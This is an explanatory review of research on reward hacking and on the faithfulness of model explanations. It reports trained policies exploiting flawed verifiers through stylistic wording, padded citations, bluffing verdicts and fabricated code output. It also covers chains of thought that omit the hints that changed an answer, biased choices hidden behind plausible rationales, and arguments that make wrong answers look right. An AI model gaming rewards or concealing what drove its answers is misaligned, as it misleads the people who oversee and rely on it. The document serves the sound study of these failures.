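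The policy trained against Skywork's model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To measure how much their style raised their scores, the team rephrased them without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the reward model gave the untrained policy's solutions an average score of 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the rephrased versions of the latter 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. In the first test, rephrasing had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02. The policy seems to have learned wordings that affect the score more than ordinary differences in style do, although the two tests used reward models of different sizes.

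The policy was far too weak for these problems, which limits what we can conclude about stronger ones. It produced hardly any right answers for training to reinforce, so it could raise its score almost only by exploiting the reward model. A stronger policy might well have improved for a while first. Agrawal and colleagues trained another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on different problems with the same Qwen reward model, and it got 31% of GSM8K right. With their own version of the reward model, which accepts fewer wrong steps, the policy got 43%, though it did slightly worse on two of the other five benchmarks. It solved no AIME problems with either reward model. The comparison doesn't include the policy's scores before training.

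### Training on scores when the true reasons are known

Tiwari and colleagues could check only whether the final answers were right. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can also score the reasons exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a software agent's request, and the model being trained has to explain the decision by citing features of the request, such as the tool, the user's role or the destination. Requests have ten features and only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all. For each decision, it lists every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that settles the decision by itself but would not if any feature were removed.

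The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason) and recall (the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers). One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the outcome. If it covers all three, its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, so its score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is 0.55. The paper calls this score faithfulness, but it measures whether the explanation is correct, not what made the policy write it.

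The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against the exact program and against seven kinds of defective verifier (the usual word in this literature for whatever supplies the reward). All runs started from a true score of 0.731 and lasted 150 steps. In the table, the selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, so 0.5 is chance. Two numbers in the last column are from two runs.

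| Verifier | Defect | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features settle the decision, however many there are | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores unnecessary features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noise | Misreads each feature with a 15% chance | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
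| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.023 or 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | A language model picks out the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The first of four patterns was padding, in which the policy learned to cite more features because a long enough list always settles the decision. In one run against the sufficiency verifier, the average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In the second run, the number of features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. Training against the recall-only verifier also led to padding. Training with the exact program raised the true score to 0.871 on average, so most of the shortfall was missed improvement rather than the fall in the score.

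The outcome-only verifier left nothing to reinforce in 137 of the 150 steps. The policy nearly always stated the right decision, so every explanation in a group got full marks and none scored above the group average.

Noise in the verifier weakened the training signal. When the verifier had a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, it misread at least one in 80% of explanations, and the policy ended up worse than it started. With a 5% chance per feature, the policy still reached 0.821.

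The other three verifiers did little or no harm. Their scores for individual explanations were often wrong, but they mostly scored the better of two explanations higher, and GRPO depends mainly on that ranking. The AI judge's good result comes from a single run with one judge, a Claude Haiku model.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Measuring the selection error requires no training. The team wrote explanations whose citations they controlled (complete, partial, padded, irrelevant) for 60 requests, and compared the verifier's ranking with the true one. (They audited the AI judge on requests from the training tasks instead.) They also recorded whether the verifier overrated or underrated explanations on average. Across their first 13 runs with defective verifiers, these measurements fitted the damage well:

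$$\text{damage} \approx k\,s\,u.$$

Damage is the true score that a policy loses compared with training on exact scores, $s$ is the selection error, and $u$ is the share of training steps that carry any signal. Estimating $u$ requires a short pilot run. The constant $k$ was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate and 0.77 for those that underrate.

In the first sufficiency run, 82 of 150 steps (0.55) carried a signal. With the selection error of 0.208 from the table, the formula predicts damage of 1.81 × 0.208 × 0.55, or about 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. This is only a rough check, because the fit used a separate audit on the training tasks. An overrating verifier does more damage because it rewards something the policy can learn to do, while an underrating one mostly wastes good explanations.

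The formula was fitted after the results were known, and its constants changed on replication. With a second implementation of the training, the sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten runs, but only between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the first implementation. In three of the ten, the damage was within two standard errors of zero. The constants came out at about 0.57 and 0.18. None of the explanations the team tried (the number of trained parameters, numerical precision and the amount of training) accounted for the gap. As predicted, giving a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, a better start turned negligible damage into clear damage, so a policy may need some competence before it can exploit a verifier.

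The four patterns recurred, as did the greater harm from overrating. A developer can therefore use the audit to choose between verifiers and to know what kind of failure to look for, but not to predict how much damage to expect. Nobody has tested it on policies above 4 billion parameters, and it requires a trusted ranking of the test explanations, which is easy to get for access rules but hard for research plans.

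Even the exact score rewarded padding when the task changed. The team asked the trained policies to explain decisions under real, published access rules. The policy that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779, because it cited nearly everything. This gave it a recall of 0.965, although its precision tied for the lowest of any variant.

Similar audits exist for code, where the verifier is a set of tests. Arunkumar and colleagues cite one by Rajan (2026), which found that the tests for 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, accept an incorrect solution.

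### Are noisy verifiers good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, are more optimistic. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the verifier, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they inverted all the results for a group of answers with probability $\epsilon$. The model's performance stayed within one percentage point of that of a model trained on uncorrupted results up to $\epsilon = 0.2$ and within about two points at 0.3, but dropped substantially at 0.4 and above.

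Some algebra explains why. GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely. Inverting every reward in a group turns the advantage $A$ into $-A$, so on average it is

$$(1-\epsilon)A + \epsilon(-A) = (1-2\epsilon)A.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.2$, 60% of the signal is left and still points in the right direction. It disappears only at 0.5.

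The paper's claims are more cautious than its title. There were only 90 test problems, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. More importantly, the team drew the noise afresh every time, so the policy had no pattern to learn. When the team used AI judges instead, the results depended heavily on the judge. Clean training reached a peak of 0.900, compared with 0.871 for a judge with 30 billion parameters and 0.704 for one with 4 billion. With the smaller judge, the policy then got worse while the judge's scores continued to rise. These are single runs, but they look much more like overoptimisation than random noise.

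Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic verifier errors. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Training with an error-free verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. The models could overcome even extreme false rejections. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, learned to confuse the language detector with repetitive English words.

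Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, the policy learned to give approximate answers, and by about step 50 nearly every answer got full marks. Accuracy stopped improving well short of 90%. When the verifier accepted anything containing a certain word, the result depended on the word. With "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when the word was "python", because the policy began to write code and make up its output.

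Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by the initial frequency of the outputs that trigger the error and by whether their true scores are above or below average. Common triggers with below-average scores lead to collapse, while common triggers with above-average scores lead to a plateau. Rare triggers with below-average scores tend to disappear. The initial false-acceptance rate predicts the outcome poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer started with fewer false acceptances than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results.

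So an imperfect verifier is good enough if its errors don't depend on anything the policy can change, and if right answers still score higher on average. A test server that sometimes crashes can reasonably be said to meet these conditions, but a reward model doesn't, because its errors depend on the text it scores. Even random noise can do harm, as the damage from misreading 15% of features shows. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' runs at that noise level also collapsed to a true score of 0.083 when they didn't limit the size of the training updates.

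Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a hard-to-avoid error, rewarding a verdict that nobody can check. A model says whether a program is correct. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm, but no test can confirm "correct". Suppose "correct" always earns $b$ and a working counterexample earns $r$. If the model finds working counterexamples with probability $p$, then on a buggy program it earns more on average by answering "correct" whenever $b > pr$. One of their models had $p = 0.735$, so with $r = 1$ it would earn more by calling buggy programs correct for any $b$ above 0.735.

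No run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the evidence was really checked. On a set of logic puzzles with the same structure, at a ratio of 0.95, all four models whose evidence a program checked recovered after an early decline. Four others received the same average reward at the start, but it was given at random, regardless of whether their evidence was valid. All four ended up bluffing, since better evidence did not increase their reward. Too high a reward for answering "buggy" also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

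Occasional strong checks can help during training. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Where the policy's performance would otherwise have levelled off, using the perfect verifier on one training step in ten brought it close to the result of clean training. Where performance would have collapsed, one step in ten only slowed the decline, and preventing collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty verifier and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

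## Does a model's justification say why it gave its answer?

A reward model's score can't show whether a justification is faithful. Some researchers look for evidence of faithfulness in the internal activity of the model that wrote the justification, but most tests are behavioural. Researchers change the question or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice chemistry question. A researcher asks again in a new conversation, adding that a professor favours B, and the model now answers B. The added sentence is the only difference between the two prompts, so it presumably changed the answer. But the model's chain of thought justifies B on chemical grounds and never mentions the professor.

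Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found that cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion shifted models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a long and thorough derivation is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. Models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

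Young tested 12 models with published weights on the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. These rates depend a good deal on how acknowledgements are identified, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

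They also depend on which text one reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a keyword search of 10,506 cases found the hint in the chain of thought but not the visible answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither text in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. It's less clear that the models "know" about the hint's influence, as the title puts it, because a keyword search also counts lines such as "the professor suggests B, but I'll work it out myself", which mention the hint but deny its influence.

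An omitted hint shows that a justification is incomplete, but a justification that mentions the hint can still be inaccurate elsewhere. Chance can also look like influence. If a model changes its answer in 15% of cases after a hint, but would have changed it in 5% of cases if simply asked again, a third of the apparent influence is due to chance. Fixing the model's random choices, as Young did, doesn't fully solve this. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that even removing a comma can change a model's answer. The professor's sentence might also have changed the answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning, in which case the justification would have left out little.

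A bigger problem is that newer models increasingly ignore planted hints, which leaves few cases to study. A model that ignores the professor's suggestion may still give a false account of how it chose C. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this problem a vanishing signal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They quote Anthropic's admission in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

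### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Another approach changes the chain of thought instead of the question. In the correct flamingo solution, 12 birds stay pink, adding 18 on Sunday makes 30, and 30 − 6 = 24. A researcher can cut the text after the 12 and make the model answer immediately. If it still answers 24, it didn't need the rest of the text. The researcher can also change the 12 to 14. A model that works from the written number should then get 14 + 18 − 6 = 26. If it answers 24, it either didn't use the number or corrected the mistake.

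Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on Claude models in 2023, and Young reports that how much the answers depended on the text varied widely from task to task. Whatever the result, these tests don't settle whether the text is faithful. A model that gives the same answer without the text may still have counted the birds silently in exactly the way it then wrote down, and the text would then be accurate. When the answer does depend on the text, the text may affect it through a different process from the one it describes.

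*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number is calculated from the earlier ones by a formula. A program could write the sequence as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 by adding 10 to each number when it writes it and subtracting 10 when it reads it back. Changing any of these numbers would change the final result, so the sequence would pass a test of causal influence, but a reader who didn't know about the added 10 would misunderstand it. Even the unaltered sequence contains only the results, not the formula. A model's words could likewise be useful to the model while misleading a reader, though the example doesn't show how often that happens.

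### Causal importance and sufficiency

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) turned the cutting test into a graded measure. They wanted to know what happens to reasoning when reinforcement learning rewards only right final answers, now a standard way to train reasoning models.

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its answer after only the first $k$ tokens of a chain of thought that has $T$ tokens. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

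$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

Bernoulli($p$) stands for a two-way choice between that answer, with probability $p$, and anything else. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose a chain has four steps and we measure after each. If the probability of the final answer goes 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.98, the CIR is about 0.42. If it goes 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, the CIR is about 0.002, because the model had in effect settled on its answer before the reasoning got going. (A chain that finds the answer early and spends the rest of its length checking it also gets a low CIR, although the checks may be worth having.)

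The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is about the reader. The team deletes the final answer wherever it occurs in the reasoning. Then it gives what is left to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and asks for the answer twice. Call the answer $a_1$ when GPT-4o-mini also gets the question and $a_2$ when it doesn't. Then

$$\text{SR} = \mathbb{1}[a_1 = a_2],$$

which is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

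"12 + 18 = 30 pink, then subtract the 6 white" should score 1 because it is enough to get 24 without the question, but "I count the birds of each colour and compare" isn't enough. SR is lenient, since the two answers only have to match each other. It also doesn't measure faithfulness, because a model could recall 24 first and then write a derivation that is just as sufficient.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and calculations that a program can mark. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, for example, the model learned to write out slopes and equations of lines. On problems about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, it got more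 answers right, but its reasoning shrank to vague plans.

CIR held steady or rose on 21 tasks, so these counts don't show that outcome rewards generally stop models from using their reasoning. But they do show that rising accuracy is poor evidence that a model uses the reasoning it writes. A control experiment supports this without any artificial cuts. The team trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. Where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the direct version did about 5 points better on average. Where at least one had ended high, the version with reasoning did 18 points better.

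### Predicting the model's other answers

A faithful explanation should also help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age, a reader should have more reason to expect a different diagnosis for a younger patient with the same symptoms. Mayne and colleagues built their test on this idea.

They used seven sets of two-way decisions, including diagnoses, income predictions, whether an employee will leave, and dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. A model answered a question and explained its answer. The researchers then chose a similar case, which in the six tabular datasets was a real record that differed in at most two features. Five other language models had to predict the first model's answer to the new case. They did this once knowing only its original answer, and once with the explanation as well.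 The measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The explanations therefore fixed about 35% of the wrong predictions (9.55 of a possible 27.5 points), net of any new errors they caused. This measure, the NSG, was positive for all 18 models in the study, ranging from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got 28%. NSG rose with size among the Qwen models, but there was no clear trend among the closed ones, and more reasoning effort made little difference. Developers have since replaced the closed models in the study.

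This improvement may only partly reflect faithfulness. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the answer to change far too often. For example, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and the explanations reduced this to 18%. Any fluent explanation might have had that effect by making the original answer look firm. The two strongest predictors had less of this bias, and the explanations fixed only about a quarter of their errors.

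The team checked by swapping in an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer:

| Family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model's own explanations were always better than an outsider's, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems right, but the advantage is small, since an outsider's guess at the reasons gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. This doesn't show that the explanations are false, because models that agree on an answer may often agree for the same reasons. But the headline figure of one-third mostly measures how well a plausible explanation works, whoever writes it.

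The study also counts "highly misleading" explanations, where all five predictors were wrong after reading them. These made up about 15% of explanations from the smallest models and 6–9% from the larger and closed ones. The count doesn't require that the predictors were right beforehand, so some of these explanations may just have failed to help. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its prediction of a person's income without mentioning race or marital status, but changed the prediction when those details changed.

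Such cases don't seem to reflect a general habit of hiding social bias. In the income data, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two people differed in race, sex or age, but they were more likely to mislead when the two differed in education or occupation. Random variation isn't the main cause either. A predictor that knew the most likely answer to every question could have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, more than double what their explanations achieved. NSG was lowest on the car dilemmas, averaging 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30% on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made predictions worse.

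An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose a model bases its diabetes predictions on the number of pregnancies, but its explanation cites age. Older women in the data have usually had more pregnancies, so the explanation would still predict the model's answers quite well. Real records make the test cases natural, but they also preserve such correlations.

### Training for faithfulness

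Outcome rewards don't guarantee reasoning that matters, so several teams have tried to train for it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues report two remedies. One is to have the model imitate a few good examples before reinforcement learning starts. They tested this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero, using chains of thought from o3-mini as the examples. Training on 64 examples first raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4 and the final SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy tended to rise too.

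The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding one generally raised the other as well, and accuracy on the training tasks stayed about the same. A model could earn a high SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the team also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and this improved too.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, are sceptical of the added rewards. Cutting text removes information, so a high score may only show that the information was missing. One way to raise CIR is to keep the answer uncertain until the last line. They found that rewards based on cuts or planted errors could lead to less informative reasoning and less self-correction. Their alternative keeps every step but shuffles the order:

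$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(\tilde{s}^{(j)}\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, $s$ is the original chain and each $\tilde{s}^{(j)}$ is one of $M$ shuffled versions. Among the right answers to a question, those with a higher $F$ earn more. The team trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on new puzzles of the same kinds and on five kinds it hadn't met in training:

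| Training | Accuracy, same kinds of puzzle | Accuracy, new kinds of puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| Right answers only | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Right answers and CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| Right answers and SR | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| Right answers and shuffling | 34.5% | 46.8% |

The lead of 3 points in the last column amounts to 15 problems out of 500. The fall with CIR is more worrying, because accuracy on new kinds of puzzle ended below that of the untrained model. The result for hints is more encouraging: across 27 datasets, the model trained with shuffling acknowledged 34.0% of the hints that had changed its answer, compared with 20.2% for the best of the other methods. The reward didn't involve hints, so the model improved on a task that the training didn't target. It still failed to acknowledge about two-thirds of these hints. $F$ comes from a frozen copy of the starting model,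 so it doesn't directly measure whether the newly trained model uses its steps.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward a model for disclosing what influenced its answer. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers that Jordan wants to help, but when the word "secretly" is inserted, it answers that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should therefore mention "secretly". If the word hadn't changed the answer, the explanation should leave it out. The model gets a reward of 1 when its explanation follows this rule and 0 when it doesn't. Half of the inserted words in the data change the answer, so the model can't score well by always mentioning the inserted word or by never mentioning it.

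The score is the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and whether the justification mentions it. For inserted words, it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If a model mentions about half of the words, those scores correspond to 77% and 70% of cases right. The paper reports higher scores for hints about someone's opinion, but it prints the same numbers for reinforcement learning and for a different training method, so one set is probably a mistake. That other method taught the models to predict whether a word had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this, but they still didn't mention the word when explaining their answers.

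The gains carried over to new datasets but barely to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinion hints. Training on opinion hints didn't help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer either way. This is a serious limit because the influences that matter most are ones nobody thought to plant. The gains may also be partly illusory. Cheah and colleagues used the model before training to identify which words were influential, and they acknowledge that its decisions may have drifted towards those labels. The scoring program looked only for forms of the inserted word, so a model could earn points without explaining how the word had mattered.

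Ordinary training may also help. Mayne and colleagues measured NSG at successive stages of training for Olmo 3, an open family of models. NSG rose after the initial training on text, and for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model it peaked at 34.3% after the last round of reinforcement learning. Rewarding right answers can evidently leave a model's reasoning on some puzzles with no effect on its answers, without making its explanations of other decisions less informative.

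### How much credit do explanations deserve?

Levy and colleagues think that readers shouldn't treat reasoning text as an explanation. They compare a language model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but forgets everything every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The words on the board help that person continue, but they don't record the thinking done in between. The comparison explains well why text can be useful without being faithful. But the paper also says outright that the text isn't a faithful explanation, and the evidence doesn't support that as a general rule. For example, when Anthropic's researchers studied a model's answer about the square root of 0.64, they found the written intermediate step inside the model too.

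Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that genuine introspection is unlikely because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. The small advantage of models' own explanations counts against the strong form of this claim. This advantage appeared even in the Gemma models, which write no hidden reasoning that they could later summarise.

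*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) is about language models that explain human decisions, but its distinctions also apply to models that justify their own answers. It treats predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it as separate achievements that each need their own evidence. Crediting a model with an explanation requires specifying what the account should get right and then ruling out a mere narrator, who knows the choice and invents good reasons for it. The swapped explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues are close to what such a narrator would produce. By Wang's standard, most of the one-third improvement is evidence of plausible rationales, and only the last few points are evidence of something more.

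### Can readers judge the argument on its merits?

Whether a justification says why the model gave its answer may not matter, because an argument is as good as its steps, wherever it came from. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate critically, but they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

A proof can be judged on its merits, however the model reached its answer. If every step follows, the theorem is true, even if the model recalled the result and constructed the derivation afterwards. Everything that bears on the conclusion is on the page, so a mathematician or a program such as Lean can check it. A reader who skips the steps is relying on the source of the proof, and then it matters again whether the model derived the result or guessed it. One correct proof is also weak evidence that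 the model's next proof will be correct, because a model that recalled this theorem may fail on a new one, whereas a model that derived it might not.

A claim about a motive is different because it is a claim about the model. When GPT-5.2 let the car continue, it gave a principle that some philosophers would defend. A reader couldn't find the problem by examining the principle, because the problem was that the model didn't follow it. This showed only when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

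The same difficulty affects any decision that leaves room for discretion. Suppose an employer asks a model to choose between two applicants, one with more experience and one with better qualifications, and there is a good argument for either. If the model is biased toward men, it can cite experience when the man has more of it and qualifications when his are better. Each justification is true and relevant. A reader who judges them one at a time will accept them all, so this check has a false-acceptance rate of 100% for improper motives. To detect the bias, the employer would have to test the model's choices, for example by swapping the names on the applications and asking again. The employer could also decide beforehand how to weigh experience against qualifications, which removes the discretion and lets a reader check each decision.

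Many practical questions have parts of both kinds. If a model recommends a treatment, a doctor can check each finding it cites and whether the finding supports the treatment. But the doctor can't tell from the argument whether the model left out a finding that pointed the other way, or how it weighed the side effects. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the model should give the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The model's own reasons then matter less because the doctor weighs the evidence, but the model's choice of evidence can still bias the decision.

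## Do justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Someone who treats a justification as an argument, whatever produced the answer, still has to judge whether the argument is any good. Researchers speak of appropriate reliance when people accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. An explanation that makes people accept more answers of both kinds doesn't achieve this, but it can easily look as if it does. Here is an invented example in which people judge 200 answers:

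| | Accepted without an explanation | Accepted with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 right answers | 60 | 75 |
| 100 wrong answers | 40 | 55 |

With the explanations, people accept 130 of the 200 answers instead of 100. They accept 15 more right answers but also 15 more wrong ones, so they still judge only 120 of the 200 correctly.

If 90% of the answers had been right, the same explanations would have raised the share of correct judgments from 60% to 72%, because agreeing more often makes people correct more often when the model is usually right. A study therefore needs many wrong answers and has to count them separately. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that explanations improved the accuracy of 20 volunteers on 12 questions by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. The explanations could have produced both gains by helping people think, or merely by getting them to agree with a good model.

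### Exam problems that readers can't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, counted right and wrong answers separately. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. The language model DeepSeek-R1 had got four of the eight right and four wrong, and participants earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people:

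| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Answer and full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

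The paper concludes that chains of thought and one-sided arguments increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The table doesn't really support this. The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, but by 14 points for right answers and only 4 for wrong ones. The paper also says the two-sided arguments were the only format that improved both columns, but the summaries did too.

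None of these differences is very reliable. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a gap of 7 points between two groups is only about one standard error. The rises of 14 and 15 points are about two standard errors, without accounting for each person having made several of the judgments. The safest conclusion is that these readers accepted roughly half of the wrong answers regardless of what they were shown.

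Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the actual chains of thought. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and otherwise 36% of the time. The published rates imply that about 55% of the answers in the first group were right and 44% in the second. So a reader's impression of the chain of thought did carry a little information, but people gave it far more weight than it deserved. (Some may have called it helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.)

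### Arguments for wrong answers

DeepSeek-R1 made its mistakes unprompted, but other researchers have told models to defend wrong answers, to test how persuasive a bad argument can be. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. They had models argue for the second-best answer to 500 common-sense questions. People rated how convincing each answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument. GPT-4's arguments raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53, Claude's from 3.66 to 3.72, and GPT-3.5's from 3.74 to 3.84. The comparison between models means little, because GPT-4's starting average was 0.7 points below Claude's for what appear to be the same answers, and no model's arguments raised ratings by that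 much. People also rated only wrong answers, so the study doesn't show whether arguments for right answers would have raised ratings more.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, filled that gap with 3,000 human ratings. They took 100 common-sense questions, each with its right answer and one wrong one, and had GPT-4o argue for and against both. People then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). These are the averages over the two question sets they used:

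| Arguments shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

All three kinds of argument narrowed the gap. Supporting arguments made wrong answers look more plausible, as one would expect, but they also made right answers look less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious creates doubt. If someone wants to listen to talk radio in private, a bedroom is a perfectly good place, and a paragraph defending the idea may make a reader wonder what is wrong with it. (The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the difference could be due to different raters.)

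The arguments also swayed the 17 language models that rated the same answers. Supporting arguments raised their ratings of both right and wrong answers, but raised the ratings of wrong answers roughly two to four times as much.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to each rate their trust in 40 answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong, and a language model had written an explanation for every one. In about 65% of cases, participants said they based their rating mainly on the explanation. In those cases, average trust ratings were about the same for wrong answers (4.53) and right ones (4.59).

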